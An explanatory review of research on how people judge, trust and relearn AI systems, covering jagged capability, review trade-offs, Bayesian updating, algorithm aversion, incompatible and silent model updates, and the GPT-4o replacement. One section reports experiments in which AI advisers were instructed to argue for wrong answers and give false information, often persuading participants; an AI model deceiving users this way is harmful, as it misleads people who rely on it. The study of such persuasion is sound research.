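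Suppose there are ten questions of each type. The user gives the arithmetic-only AI the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She gives the more capable AI all thirty questions, and it gets twenty right and ten wrong. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, the more capable AI is worth 20 − 10α to her and the other is worth 10, so the more capable AI is the worse choice whenever α is greater than 1. She could avoid the problem by learning where the AI fails, but nothing in its performance so far would lead her to look there.

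To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers tested eight of them and used BERT to estimate what people would expect of each. It makes sense to use an AI on a question only if the probability *b* that it is right satisfies *b* ≥ α/(1 + α), where α is the harm of a mistake relative to the benefit of a right answer. The threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit (α = 1) and 99% when the harm is 99 times as large. A model's score is higher when people have high expectations on the questions it gets right and, with weight α, low expectations on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

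The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, the best score was only 0.392, for the much smaller Alpaca. When α is very large, the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* over the questions that the model gets wrong, so people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it fails, and Alpaca about 61%. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, a difference of one percentage point may well be due to chance. The score also ignores how many questions each model gets wrong. A model that fails ten questions can score worse than one that fails a hundred if people are slightly more confident in it on the questions it fails, even though most users would prefer the model with fewer failures.

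BERT predicted the beliefs used in this test; they were not collected from people who had used GPT-4. The mathematical example proves that a more capable model can be worse in practice, but the data do not establish that GPT-4 was. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they studied generalization from only one answer at a time, and that people's generalizations may change as they learn more about AI.

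### Jagged capability

The calculus example is an imaginary case of jagged capability. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Jaggedness matters because people tend to assume that ability is even across tasks. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, and still did after seeing evidence against it.

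People also assume that what they find difficult will be difficult for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) calls this "human projection" and tests it on mathematics problems for which human difficulty was unrelated to ChatGPT's performance. People still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict what ChatGPT would get right, even after many further observations. Judging by human difficulty works well enough with colleagues, since someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus.

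*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops or the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, despite AI's successes in mathematics that year. None of the six models solved any of the tangled-loop problems. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, so learning what one model can see would not tell a user much about what another can.

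The developers have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting any finding that AI cannot do something whenever a new model appears. A user's knowledge of where one model fails soon goes out of date, but the belief that AI does some tasks well and others badly will stay useful for longer.

The best-known demonstration of jagged capability is an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as a working paper in 2023. Some consultants had GPT-4, others had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, and the rest had no AI. On 18 subtasks involving product ideas and marketing, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more work, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results.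 On a business problem that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, 84.5% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows that experienced consultants, working in their own field, could not tell where GPT-4's ability ended. The researchers designed the business problem to make GPT-4 fail, so the experiment does not measure how often consultants meet such problems at work. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well solve the problem.

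One recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that jaggedness itself puts people off. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how 577 US adults saw an AI tool make mistakes on either simple or complex diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Human projection would make mistakes on simple diagrams more damaging, but the average bids were 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, not a significant difference. More mistakes did lower the bids. The tool did only one kind of task and its pattern of mistakes was easy to see, unlike that of a chatbot used for tasks as different as tax questions and wedding speeches.

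### The scaling paradox

A user who misjudges an AI may check its work too little or too much. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) built a mathematical model of how this affects output as AI improves.

In the model, a worker has *C* hours to spend on projects. Each project takes *t*₀ hours to set up. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where *s* is the scale of the AI on a logarithmic measure and α is how effectively scale turns into success at this kind of work. (This α has nothing to do with the cost of mistakes above.) The worker cannot tell in advance whether the AI has succeeded, so she spends *t* hours reviewing every project. If the AI has failed, she fixes the problem with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

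R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C/(t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows *s*, since she can see which version she is using, but she may be wrong about α. She chooses the review time that would be best if her belief, written α̂, were correct, but her output depends on the true α.

The table shows the number of successful projects in an example with 100 hours of work and one hour of setup per project. It compares three workers: one with an accurate belief, one whose α̂ is three times the true value, and one whose α̂ is a third of the true value.

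| AI's success rate without review | Accurate worker | Overestimates AI | Underestimates AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 9.5% | 33.4 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| 20.6% | 35.7 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| 33.0% | 39.6 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| 50.0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

When the AI succeeds 20.6% of the time, the overestimating worker believes it succeeds half the time. She decides that reviewing isn't worthwhile and starts new projects instead, and her output falls by about a third compared with having no AI. The paradox is that the AI has improved but the results have got worse. Qi and Wang prove that this occurs whenever α̂ exceeds α by more than a factor that depends on the setup time. It happens only at intermediate levels of AI ability, because nobody is tempted to stop reviewing a very weak AI's work, and a strong enough AI makes review unnecessary.

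The underestimating worker never has this problem, because her output rises with every improvement in the AI, though more slowly than it could. She is the one who resembles a person lagging behind an improving system, and in this example her mistake loses her almost no projects while the AI is weak. Once the AI succeeds half the time, she loses seven projects in fifty to unnecessary checking, while the overestimating worker loses none. If her employer pays for each use of the AI, it prefers more review and fewer projects than she would choose for herself, so a mild underestimate can increase its profit.

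Half of the AI's attempts still fail at that point, yet the best plan in the example is to stop reviewing. Qi and Wang call this the "Artificial General Intelligence" regime. It arises because a failed project in their model earns nothing but does no further harm. That might be true of advertising slogans, but wrong diagnoses harm patients. Penalizing failures in the model would make review worthwhile for longer and increase the losses from overestimating the AI.

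The model also assumes that a person's chance of fixing a failure depends only on how long she spends on it. The experiments on wrong answers suggest otherwise, since people often read a convincing mistake and accept it. If the AI's remaining errors become harder to spot as it improves, even a worker with accurate beliefs would gain less than the model predicts.

Qi and Wang have no data on how much real workers overestimate AI, so their result shows only that the paradox can happen. They also assume that the worker never learns, so someone whose α̂ is three times too high keeps it there however many projects fail. They defend this assumption by arguing that users get noisy feedback from very different tasks, often don't find out whether advice they rejected was right, and have to start learning again when a new model arrives.

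## How people revise their beliefs through use

Unlike Qi and Wang's imaginary worker, who never learns, real users change their minds about an AI as they watch it succeed and fail. Experience could correct the mistaken beliefs they start with, but that depends on how much they revise a belief when they learn whether an answer was right, and on how often they find out.

### Bayesian revision

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a belief should move in response to evidence. Researchers apply it to AI accuracy through the *Beta–Binomial model*, which treats a user's belief as if it came from cases she had already seen. If she believes that the AI is right with probability *p*, and holds this belief with the weight of *S* cases, she is in the same position as someone who has seen *S* answers and found *Sp* of them right. After *c* more right answers and *f* more wrong ones, her estimate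 should be

(Sp + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. If the AI then gets 4 of the next 10 right, the total is 12 out of 20, so she should now expect 60% accuracy. Someone who revises her estimate by half as much would expect 70%.

A user who expects an AI to answer correctly should revise her estimate of its accuracy more after a wrong answer than after a right one. If she starts at 80% and gives that estimate the weight of ten earlier cases, one right answer should raise it by 1.8 percentage points and one wrong answer should lower it by 7.3. If she gives it the weight of only two cases, one wrong answer should lower it to 53%. A sharp loss of trust after an early error can therefore be reasonable, especially if the user had little basis for her first estimate.

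Revising at half the rate could mean two different things. One user might always move half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while another might count each answer as half a case. If the AI keeps getting 40% of its answers right, the two users are close together after ten answers but far apart after a hundred:

| Answers seen | Full Bayesian revision | Moves half as far | Counts each answer as half |
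|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| 20 | 53% | 67% | 60% |
| 50 | 47% | 63% | 51% |
| 100 | 44% | 62% | 47% |

A user who counts each answer as only half an observation eventually learns how accurate the AI is, but slowly. If a user instead moves her estimate of its accuracy only half as far from her starting point as the evidence warrants, that estimate never falls below 60%, however many mistakes she sees.

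The model also assumes that the AI stays the same, so old cases never lose their weight. Suppose a user expects 60% accuracy, her estimate carries the weight of 200 cases, and an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy to 90%. After 20 more answers, 18 of them right, her estimate rises only to 63%. A newcomer who also starts at 60%, but with the weight of ten cases, reaches 80%. In the earlier model of lag, this means *k*, the fraction of the gap a user closes each month, shrinks as she gains experience. She could avoid this by giving less weight to old cases, but only if she suspects that the AI has changed.

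### When people learn whether the AI was right

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's estimates of an AI's accuracy with the Beta–Binomial standard. They recruited 240 US adults, who each did ten rounds of each of three tasks, making 7,200 rounds in all. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right when it spotted grammatical errors, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

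To find out how much weight people gave their first estimate, the researchers asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. People then revised in the right direction, but about half as much as their own answers implied they should (0.52, where 1 is full Bayesian revision). Some people's answers to the hypothetical questions made no sense, so this figure comes from 3,430 revisions that passed the strictest checks. Looser checks gave 0.47 to 0.49.

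People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one about 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could reflect optimistic people staying optimistic, because people who generally trusted automation more started with higher estimates. But the order of the tasks was random, and when the researchers left the earlier estimate out of the analysis, the AI's accuracy on one task predicted people's first estimate on the next, which optimism alone would not produce.

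Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting one's beliefs between tasks as the rational response. That standard seems too strict, because how well a system does on one task is some evidence of its general quality. But it can be poor evidence when the system's abilities are uneven. Someone who had just watched the AI fail at grammar would underestimate it on pictures, where it was nearly always right.

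The more accurate people believed the AI to be, the more likely they were to let it answer. Each additional 10 points of believed accuracy raised the odds by a little under a fifth. Among people who believed the AI was equally accurate, those more confident in their own ability let it answer less often. People who are slow to revise their beliefs about an AI will therefore tend to be slow to change how much they rely on it.

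### Beliefs that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers of their data, found that people did not change their estimate at all after 67.3% of rounds, and that it changed by less than five points after 76.4%. When they did change it, the rate was 0.95, close to full Bayesian revision. The "gate" in the title is whether a piece of feedback changes the stated belief at all. The average rate of one half therefore does not mean that most people move about half as far as they should.

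People were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them. When results were equally surprising, people were slightly more likely to change their estimate after the AI was wrong than after it was right.

The rate of 0.95 leaves out every time people should have changed their estimate and did not, so it does not mean that they learn well once they pay attention. An unchanged estimate also does not prove that someone learned nothing. A person who expects 80% should add less than two points after a right answer, and anyone who thinks in round numbers would leave the slider where it was. Biswas and colleagues say that they cannot separate rounding from real inertia with their data.

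Rounding is unlikely to explain why some people never changed their estimate within any of the three tasks. They started about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy on average and finished just as far away, although the results they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. The others cut their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1. If they had given their first guess the weight of ten cases and fully revised it by Bayes' rule, their error would have halved, to about 15. So even the people who learned probably learned slowly, although the experiment gave them the correct answer every time.

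### When nobody tells them

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people are not told the correct answers. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was an AI, except in some conversations in the fourth experiment, when it was another participant. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed the AI to give false information.

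The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind:

| Experiment | Feedback after each question? | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
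|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question the participant was sure about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: question the participant was sure about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

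The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students. With feedback, people followed the helpful AI much more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how often people followed the AI. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and confirmed this result. It also made persuasion harder by using a question that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Without feedback, the consistently wrong AI still changed people's minds 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

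In the final conversation of the third experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer, so the 67% does not show that learning helped people. Feedback had correctly taught them that the helpful AI had been right four times out of four, but it did not help them judge the answer the AI was now arguing for. Knowing the AI's record made them more likely to believe it when it was wrong.

Participants in the first experiment followed the unhelpful AI 61% of the time, which may have been reasonable. The user in the earlier example, who expects 80% accuracy with the weight of ten cases, should still expect 57% after four wrong answers. By the researchers' measure, participants were only about 60% sure of their own answer to the final question. Someone with those beliefs would have had almost as much reason to switch answers as to keep their own.

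People's failure to adjust without feedback is harder to excuse, because they did notice some of the errors. Across the first two experiments, in the first conversation, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, on questions they felt sure about. But participants who rejected a false claim did not become more sceptical of the AI's later claims. At the end of the second experiment, participants said the unhelpful AI had been wrong more often than the helpful one, yet they had followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

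Even the people who recognized that an adviser was unreliable could not tell why. After the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that the AI had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 adults recruited online. In the first conversation, the AI changed the minds of 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the human advisers. After the AI had given four right answers, its figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see evidence of error.

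That conclusion needs a small qualification, because the AI argued for the right answer more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, which made its starting figure look higher. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added later, the rate rose from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant. A good record probably adds some trust, but most of the trust was there from the start.

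These experiments are better evidence of how easily people can be misled than of how often they are. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and it is never wrong about everything. Participants also had no money at stake, whereas Biswas and colleagues paid theirs a bonus for accuracy.

### Algorithm aversion

Older research found almost the opposite problem. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, and then preferred a human forecaster who made bigger ones. The title is their term for this reluctance to use a superior algorithm.

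In their first study, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and had to predict how applicants would rank among their classmates. They could bet on their own predictions or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some people saw the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. They then earned a dollar for each of ten further predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

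The researchers also asked how often each forecaster's predictions would come that close. The last row of the table follows from the average bonus that each would have earned:

| | Statistical model | The participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen only the model | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
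| True figure | 18% | 14% |

People had expected far too much of the model, and seeing it perform brought their estimates closer to the truth. The size of the change was reasonable too. Someone who started at 47% with the weight of ten cases, and then saw 15 predictions at the model's true accuracy, should have ended at about 29%. People who saw only the model ended at 28%. (The researchers asked for these estimates after people had placed their bets, so some may have been justifying their choice.)

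People who had seen only the model lowered their estimate of it by 18 points but still expected to be right a third of the time themselves, so they compared the model with an inflated estimate of their own ability. A more realistic view of themselves might not have been enough. Across the five studies, people who had seen both the model and the human mostly bet on the human, even though they still rated the model as more accurate on average. Participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be why they forgave human errors more easily.

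*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people generally start out preferring algorithmic to human judgement. The paper notes that the contrary evidence comes largely from studies of matters of taste, such as recommending books and jokes, and from studies in which people had already seen the algorithm make a mistake.

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, when advisers were right only half the time, the AI's power to change people's minds fell from 74% to 55%, while that of human advisers barely changed, from 50% to 45%. As in the 2015 studies, errors reduced the machine's influence more than the humans'. But the AI started so far ahead that, after being wrong half the time, it was still about as persuasive as a human who had always been right.

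People therefore seem most likely to turn sharply against an algorithm when they have seen it make confirmed errors, believe in an alternative, and must make a single, final choice between the two. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, one choice covered all ten predictions. A chatbot user can decide whether to rely on each new answer, and often has no confident answer of her own.

A chatbot also argues for its answers, which a statistical model does not. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some people a hint that stated the AI's answer without reasons. With feedback, the unhelpful AI changed 6% of minds through hints, compared with 21% in conversation. The helpful one changed 25%, compared with 67%. The track record mattered for both hints and conversation, so conversation seems to have made the AIs more persuasive without stopping people from learning about their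 records.

People seem to revise their view of generative AI gradually when they can see its errors but have no rival forecaster to turn to. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the average bid for the chance to earn 50 cents was 27 cents after one error in ten attempts, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took the tool's success rate at face value and cared only about the average payoff would have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents compared with 6 in the actual bids. Part of the difference may be because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their success also depended on their skill.

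### Feedback in everyday use

Both kinds of experiment establish whether the AI was right, which everyday use often does not. Biswas and colleagues point out that many common tasks give quick feedback, including writing code, correcting grammar, filling in forms and answering questions with citations. But some of this feedback is weak. A program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong tax, and a citation helps only a user who opens it. Someone who needs help with grammar may not be able to tell whether the corrected sentence is right, whereas participants in the experiment had an answer key.

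For many other uses, feedback comes late or not at all. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult AI about things they do not know, which makes errors hard to spot. Bad pension advice may take years to show. A rejected job applicant may not know whether the chatbot's cover letter was weak or another candidate was stronger, and someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister may never find out whether the chatbot was right.

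It is unclear how far these results apply to months of use. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies take place in a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect lasts. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) says that little is understood about how trust develops in everyday use. Chat logs cover longer periods, but they record people's behavior rather than their beliefs.

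The few longer studies suggest that trust in AI tends to grow. *Open Questions* cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while recognizing its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found growing reliance on AI, possibly beyond their ability to check its work. Growing trust is not necessarily a mistake, since people may be discovering that a system is better than they thought, or the system may have improved.

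People see far more answers in months of use than in an hour in a laboratory, but a smaller share of those answers may be informative. A person might ask a chatbot five questions a day and learn for certain whether it was right on only one in ten. She would need 20 days to collect the ten results that participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues got in a single task. If her questions were spread evenly over five kinds of task, she would need 100 days to collect ten results for each, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

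The results she does collect will also be a biased sample. In the laboratory, participants saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer for themselves, so those who distrusted it could still discover that it was right. Outside the laboratory, a user who overestimates an AI keeps using it and may notice its mistakes. But a user who gave up on asking chatbots to check contracts two years ago no longer sees their answers, so she won't learn from her own experience that newer models do it better.

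## What happens when the AI changes and the user does not know

Someone who works with the same AI for months can learn which tasks to leave to it and which to do herself. An update may then change where it makes mistakes. Even if the new version is better overall, it may fail at something she has stopped checking, and she and the AI will do worse together than before.

### How a better model can lower joint performance

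Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* gives the example of a doctor who finds a diagnostic model most helpful with her older patients, for whom it has been right 95% of the time. An update raises its accuracy across all patients to 98% but introduces new mistakes with older ones. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting it with the patients for whom it has become less reliable.

A simple example shows how the loss arises. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of every 100 cases. Its user has learned which 80 and correctly handles the other 20 herself, so together they get all 100 right. After an update, the AI is right on 85 cases but fails 8 of the original 80. If she keeps the old division of labour, they now get 92 right:

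| Cases | Old model right | New model right | User and new model together, old division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that she leaves to the AI | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| 20 that she does herself | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| All 100 | 80 | 85 | 92 |

The new model can do 13 of the user's 20 cases, but this makes no difference while she still does them herself. Together they get only 92 of the 100 cases right, because the model gets 8 of the 80 cases she leaves to it wrong. That total would be the same even if the model could do all 20 of hers, which would make it 92% accurate. Once she learns the new pattern of errors, she can take over the 15 cases that the model gets wrong. If she handles those correctly too, they will again get all 100 right, and she will have five fewer cases to do by hand.

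Until then, her outdated beliefs lead her to underestimate the AI on 13 cases and overestimate it on 8.

### Compatible updates

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this problem. Their *compatibility score* is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

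In the example, C is 72/80, or 0.9. An update that introduces no new errors scores 1.

Developers usually train a new model to make as few errors as possible, whether or not the old model made the same ones. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors, so that training minimizes

L + λD

where *L* is the ordinary measure of error, *D* (the "dissonance") measures error only on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much those errors matter. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but can make it less accurate overall. This may be worthwhile. In the example, a new model that was right on only 83 cases but failed just one of the original 80 would give the user 99 correct results without any relearning.

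The researchers tried this on three prediction tasks: whether an offender would commit another crime, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan. Ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. With the penalty, they could make the models considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

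They also tested the effect on crowdworkers who made decisions with an AI's help on a simulated assembly line. The researchers updated the AI after 75 rounds. When the new version was more accurate but made errors that conflicted with what people had learned, people and the AI performed worse together. When the update was compatible, their joint performance benefited from the AI's greater accuracy.

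This loss affects only people who have learned where the AI fails. In the example, a user who accepts every answer goes from 80 right to 85 as soon as the update arrives. Many chatbot users are probably more like this user, since people are only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Incompatible updates are a bigger danger to people like the doctor, who see similar cases every day and have good reason to trust the AI on some of them.

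### Prompts that stop working

The same thing can happen to instructions written for a language model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to the things a prompt leaves out. A company's prompt for a travel chatbot might describe the chatbot's tone in detail but not tell it to mention visas. If the model mentions visas anyway, the company may come to depend on this.

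The researchers listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20, so the researchers could compare how well models met the same requirement when a prompt stated it and when it did not. They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3.

Performance on a requirement stayed about the same or improved after most updates, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. Some of these declines may be chance, because each task had at most 200 examples, so one percentage point was at most two examples. The large declines are less likely to be chance. When prompts did not state a requirement, performance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when prompts stated it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to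 make its answers easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this.

Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows. Yang and colleagues think the problem matters less to ordinary users, who usually write a prompt once and can see whether the answer is good. But someone who reuses a saved prompt for a weekly report is in much the same position as the company, and may not notice when the report stops including something the prompt never asked for.

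### Silent updates

Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour without replacing the underlying model. They can rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, or change the filters that block some answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed.

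One paper scored nine AI developers on up to 29 questions about what they tell the public. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices much better than changes in how existing models behave. By the paper's scoring, only three developers document such changes for particular versions, although its text says four. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and Meta scored lowest, with 8.

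None of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses exactly which dated version of a model the chatbot is running. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to check that the model they are using is the one the developer tested for safety. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but users cannot be sure that those results describe the model they are using.

A model's name may not show that the model has changed either. Software developers reach models through an *API*, an interface that lets their programs send requests, and they specify the model by name. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the Chinese company DeepSeek moved it through ten releases. DeepSeek documented the changes in its release notes, but users who never read the notes would have known no more than if the company had kept the changes secret.

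One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often silent updates happen, which would be hard for outsiders to measure. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Better disclosure is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so users can confirm they are running the same version as before.

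Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to components such as system prompts or filters would go into a public log. They acknowledge that developers could keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its other answers changed.

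### An undocumented change in Grok

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, seem to have observed a silent update as it happened. They asked several chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument about migration and genetics that mainstream evolutionary biology rejects.

Researchers tested the web version of xAI's Grok 4 in late October and early November 2025, and it gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33.2. When they repeated the test about a week later, every score was between 70 and 75, averaging 71.0. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. Between the two tests, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had reposted a message about a change to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation of such a change.

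These first two rounds were exploratory, and the researchers could not see what xAI had changed. But scores on the web suddenly became consistently high while the API average stayed the same, which suggests a difference in how xAI had set up the web version. By February 2026 the web version was running a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and usually scored the argument 0. The same model averaged 75 through the API, so tests of the API would have badly misrepresented what people saw on the web.

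A user could easily have missed the November change, since someone who asked the question once in October could also have received a score in the seventies. Checking Grok on more basic science would not have helped, because in every round the models correctly rated both an established claim about evolution and a discredited one.

### Whether people notice a change

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people can tell that a model has changed. The researchers asked 252 participants to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. For each of eight photos, either a Microsoft face-recognition model from 2017 or a better one from 2021, chosen at random, suggested possible matches. After every photo except the first, participants said whether the model seemed similar to the previous one or different.

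Participants were right about whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. They reported a change in 57.0% of cases where the model had changed and 61.6% of cases where it had not. This is surprising because the two models behaved very differently. In a separate test, the older model returned about 378 possible matches per photo and the newer one about 20, and participants could see the number of results when they compared the models.

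People still rated the newer model as more accurate, giving it an average of 33.6 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18.3 for the older one. They also spent less time searching its results. So they could respond to a difference in quality without realizing that the model had changed. Most comparisons involved two different photos, so participants who got worse results could reasonably blame the photo. Chatbot users have the same difficulty, since they rarely ask the same question twice and nobody prompts them to consider whether the model has changed.

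Even people who know about an update may not notice that it made the system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected the moves of a simple AI that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. The software then offered them a new version based on their corrections. The researchers warned participants that updates could make the AI worse, and most groups saw the old and new versions side by side before choosing one.

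When the update had not improved the AI overall, people who compared the two versions on the grid they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. Those who compared them on a grid that brought out the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People may have favoured an update based on their own advice, but the first group had also seen the new version only where it was most likely to have improved. Similarly, a user who tries the same favourite question on each new chatbot may learn little about what else has changed.

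### Update opacity

Users who notice a change in an AI may still be unable to explain it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases in which even experts cannot say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Suppose a doctor sees two patients with identical symptoms and histories, one before an update and one after, and the AI gives them different diagnoses. She can't tell whether the update corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one, and she may assume that the newer answer is better simply because it is newer.

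Hatherley argues that update opacity also slows people's adjustment to a new version. In the assembly-line study, joint performance eventually returned to its earlier level as people learned the new pattern of errors. This learning should take longer when people do not understand what has changed, and in a hospital the delay could harm patients.

Human experts also change their minds, often without telling their colleagues why. Medical guidelines change too, and many doctors who follow them don't know the reasons. Hatherley argues that changes to an AI are different for three reasons: doctors can ask a human expert to explain, small changes in training can alter an AI's answers dramatically, and one AI may influence millions of decisions. The point about scale is the strongest. Users can also ask a chatbot for its reasons, although its explanation may not reflect what caused the answer.

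It is less clear that users need to know why an update changed the AI's reasoning. The user in the example could get back to 100 correct results if she knew which eight cases had become unreliable, even if nobody could explain the cause. Hatherley considers "update cards", which would list changes in a system's performance and limitations, but doubts that such general information would help much with a particular decision. A card that listed the affected cases would help the user, but the developer would first have to find them.

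### The replacement of GPT-4o

The best-known dispute over a model update began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT would automatically move existing conversations to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5.

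This update was public, and people noticed it immediately. GPT-4o had a recognizable personality, and many users felt they had lost it. One user quoted by Willison had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and said the change affected their ability to work. They accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be stronger at coding and complex reasoning, but did not need those abilities.

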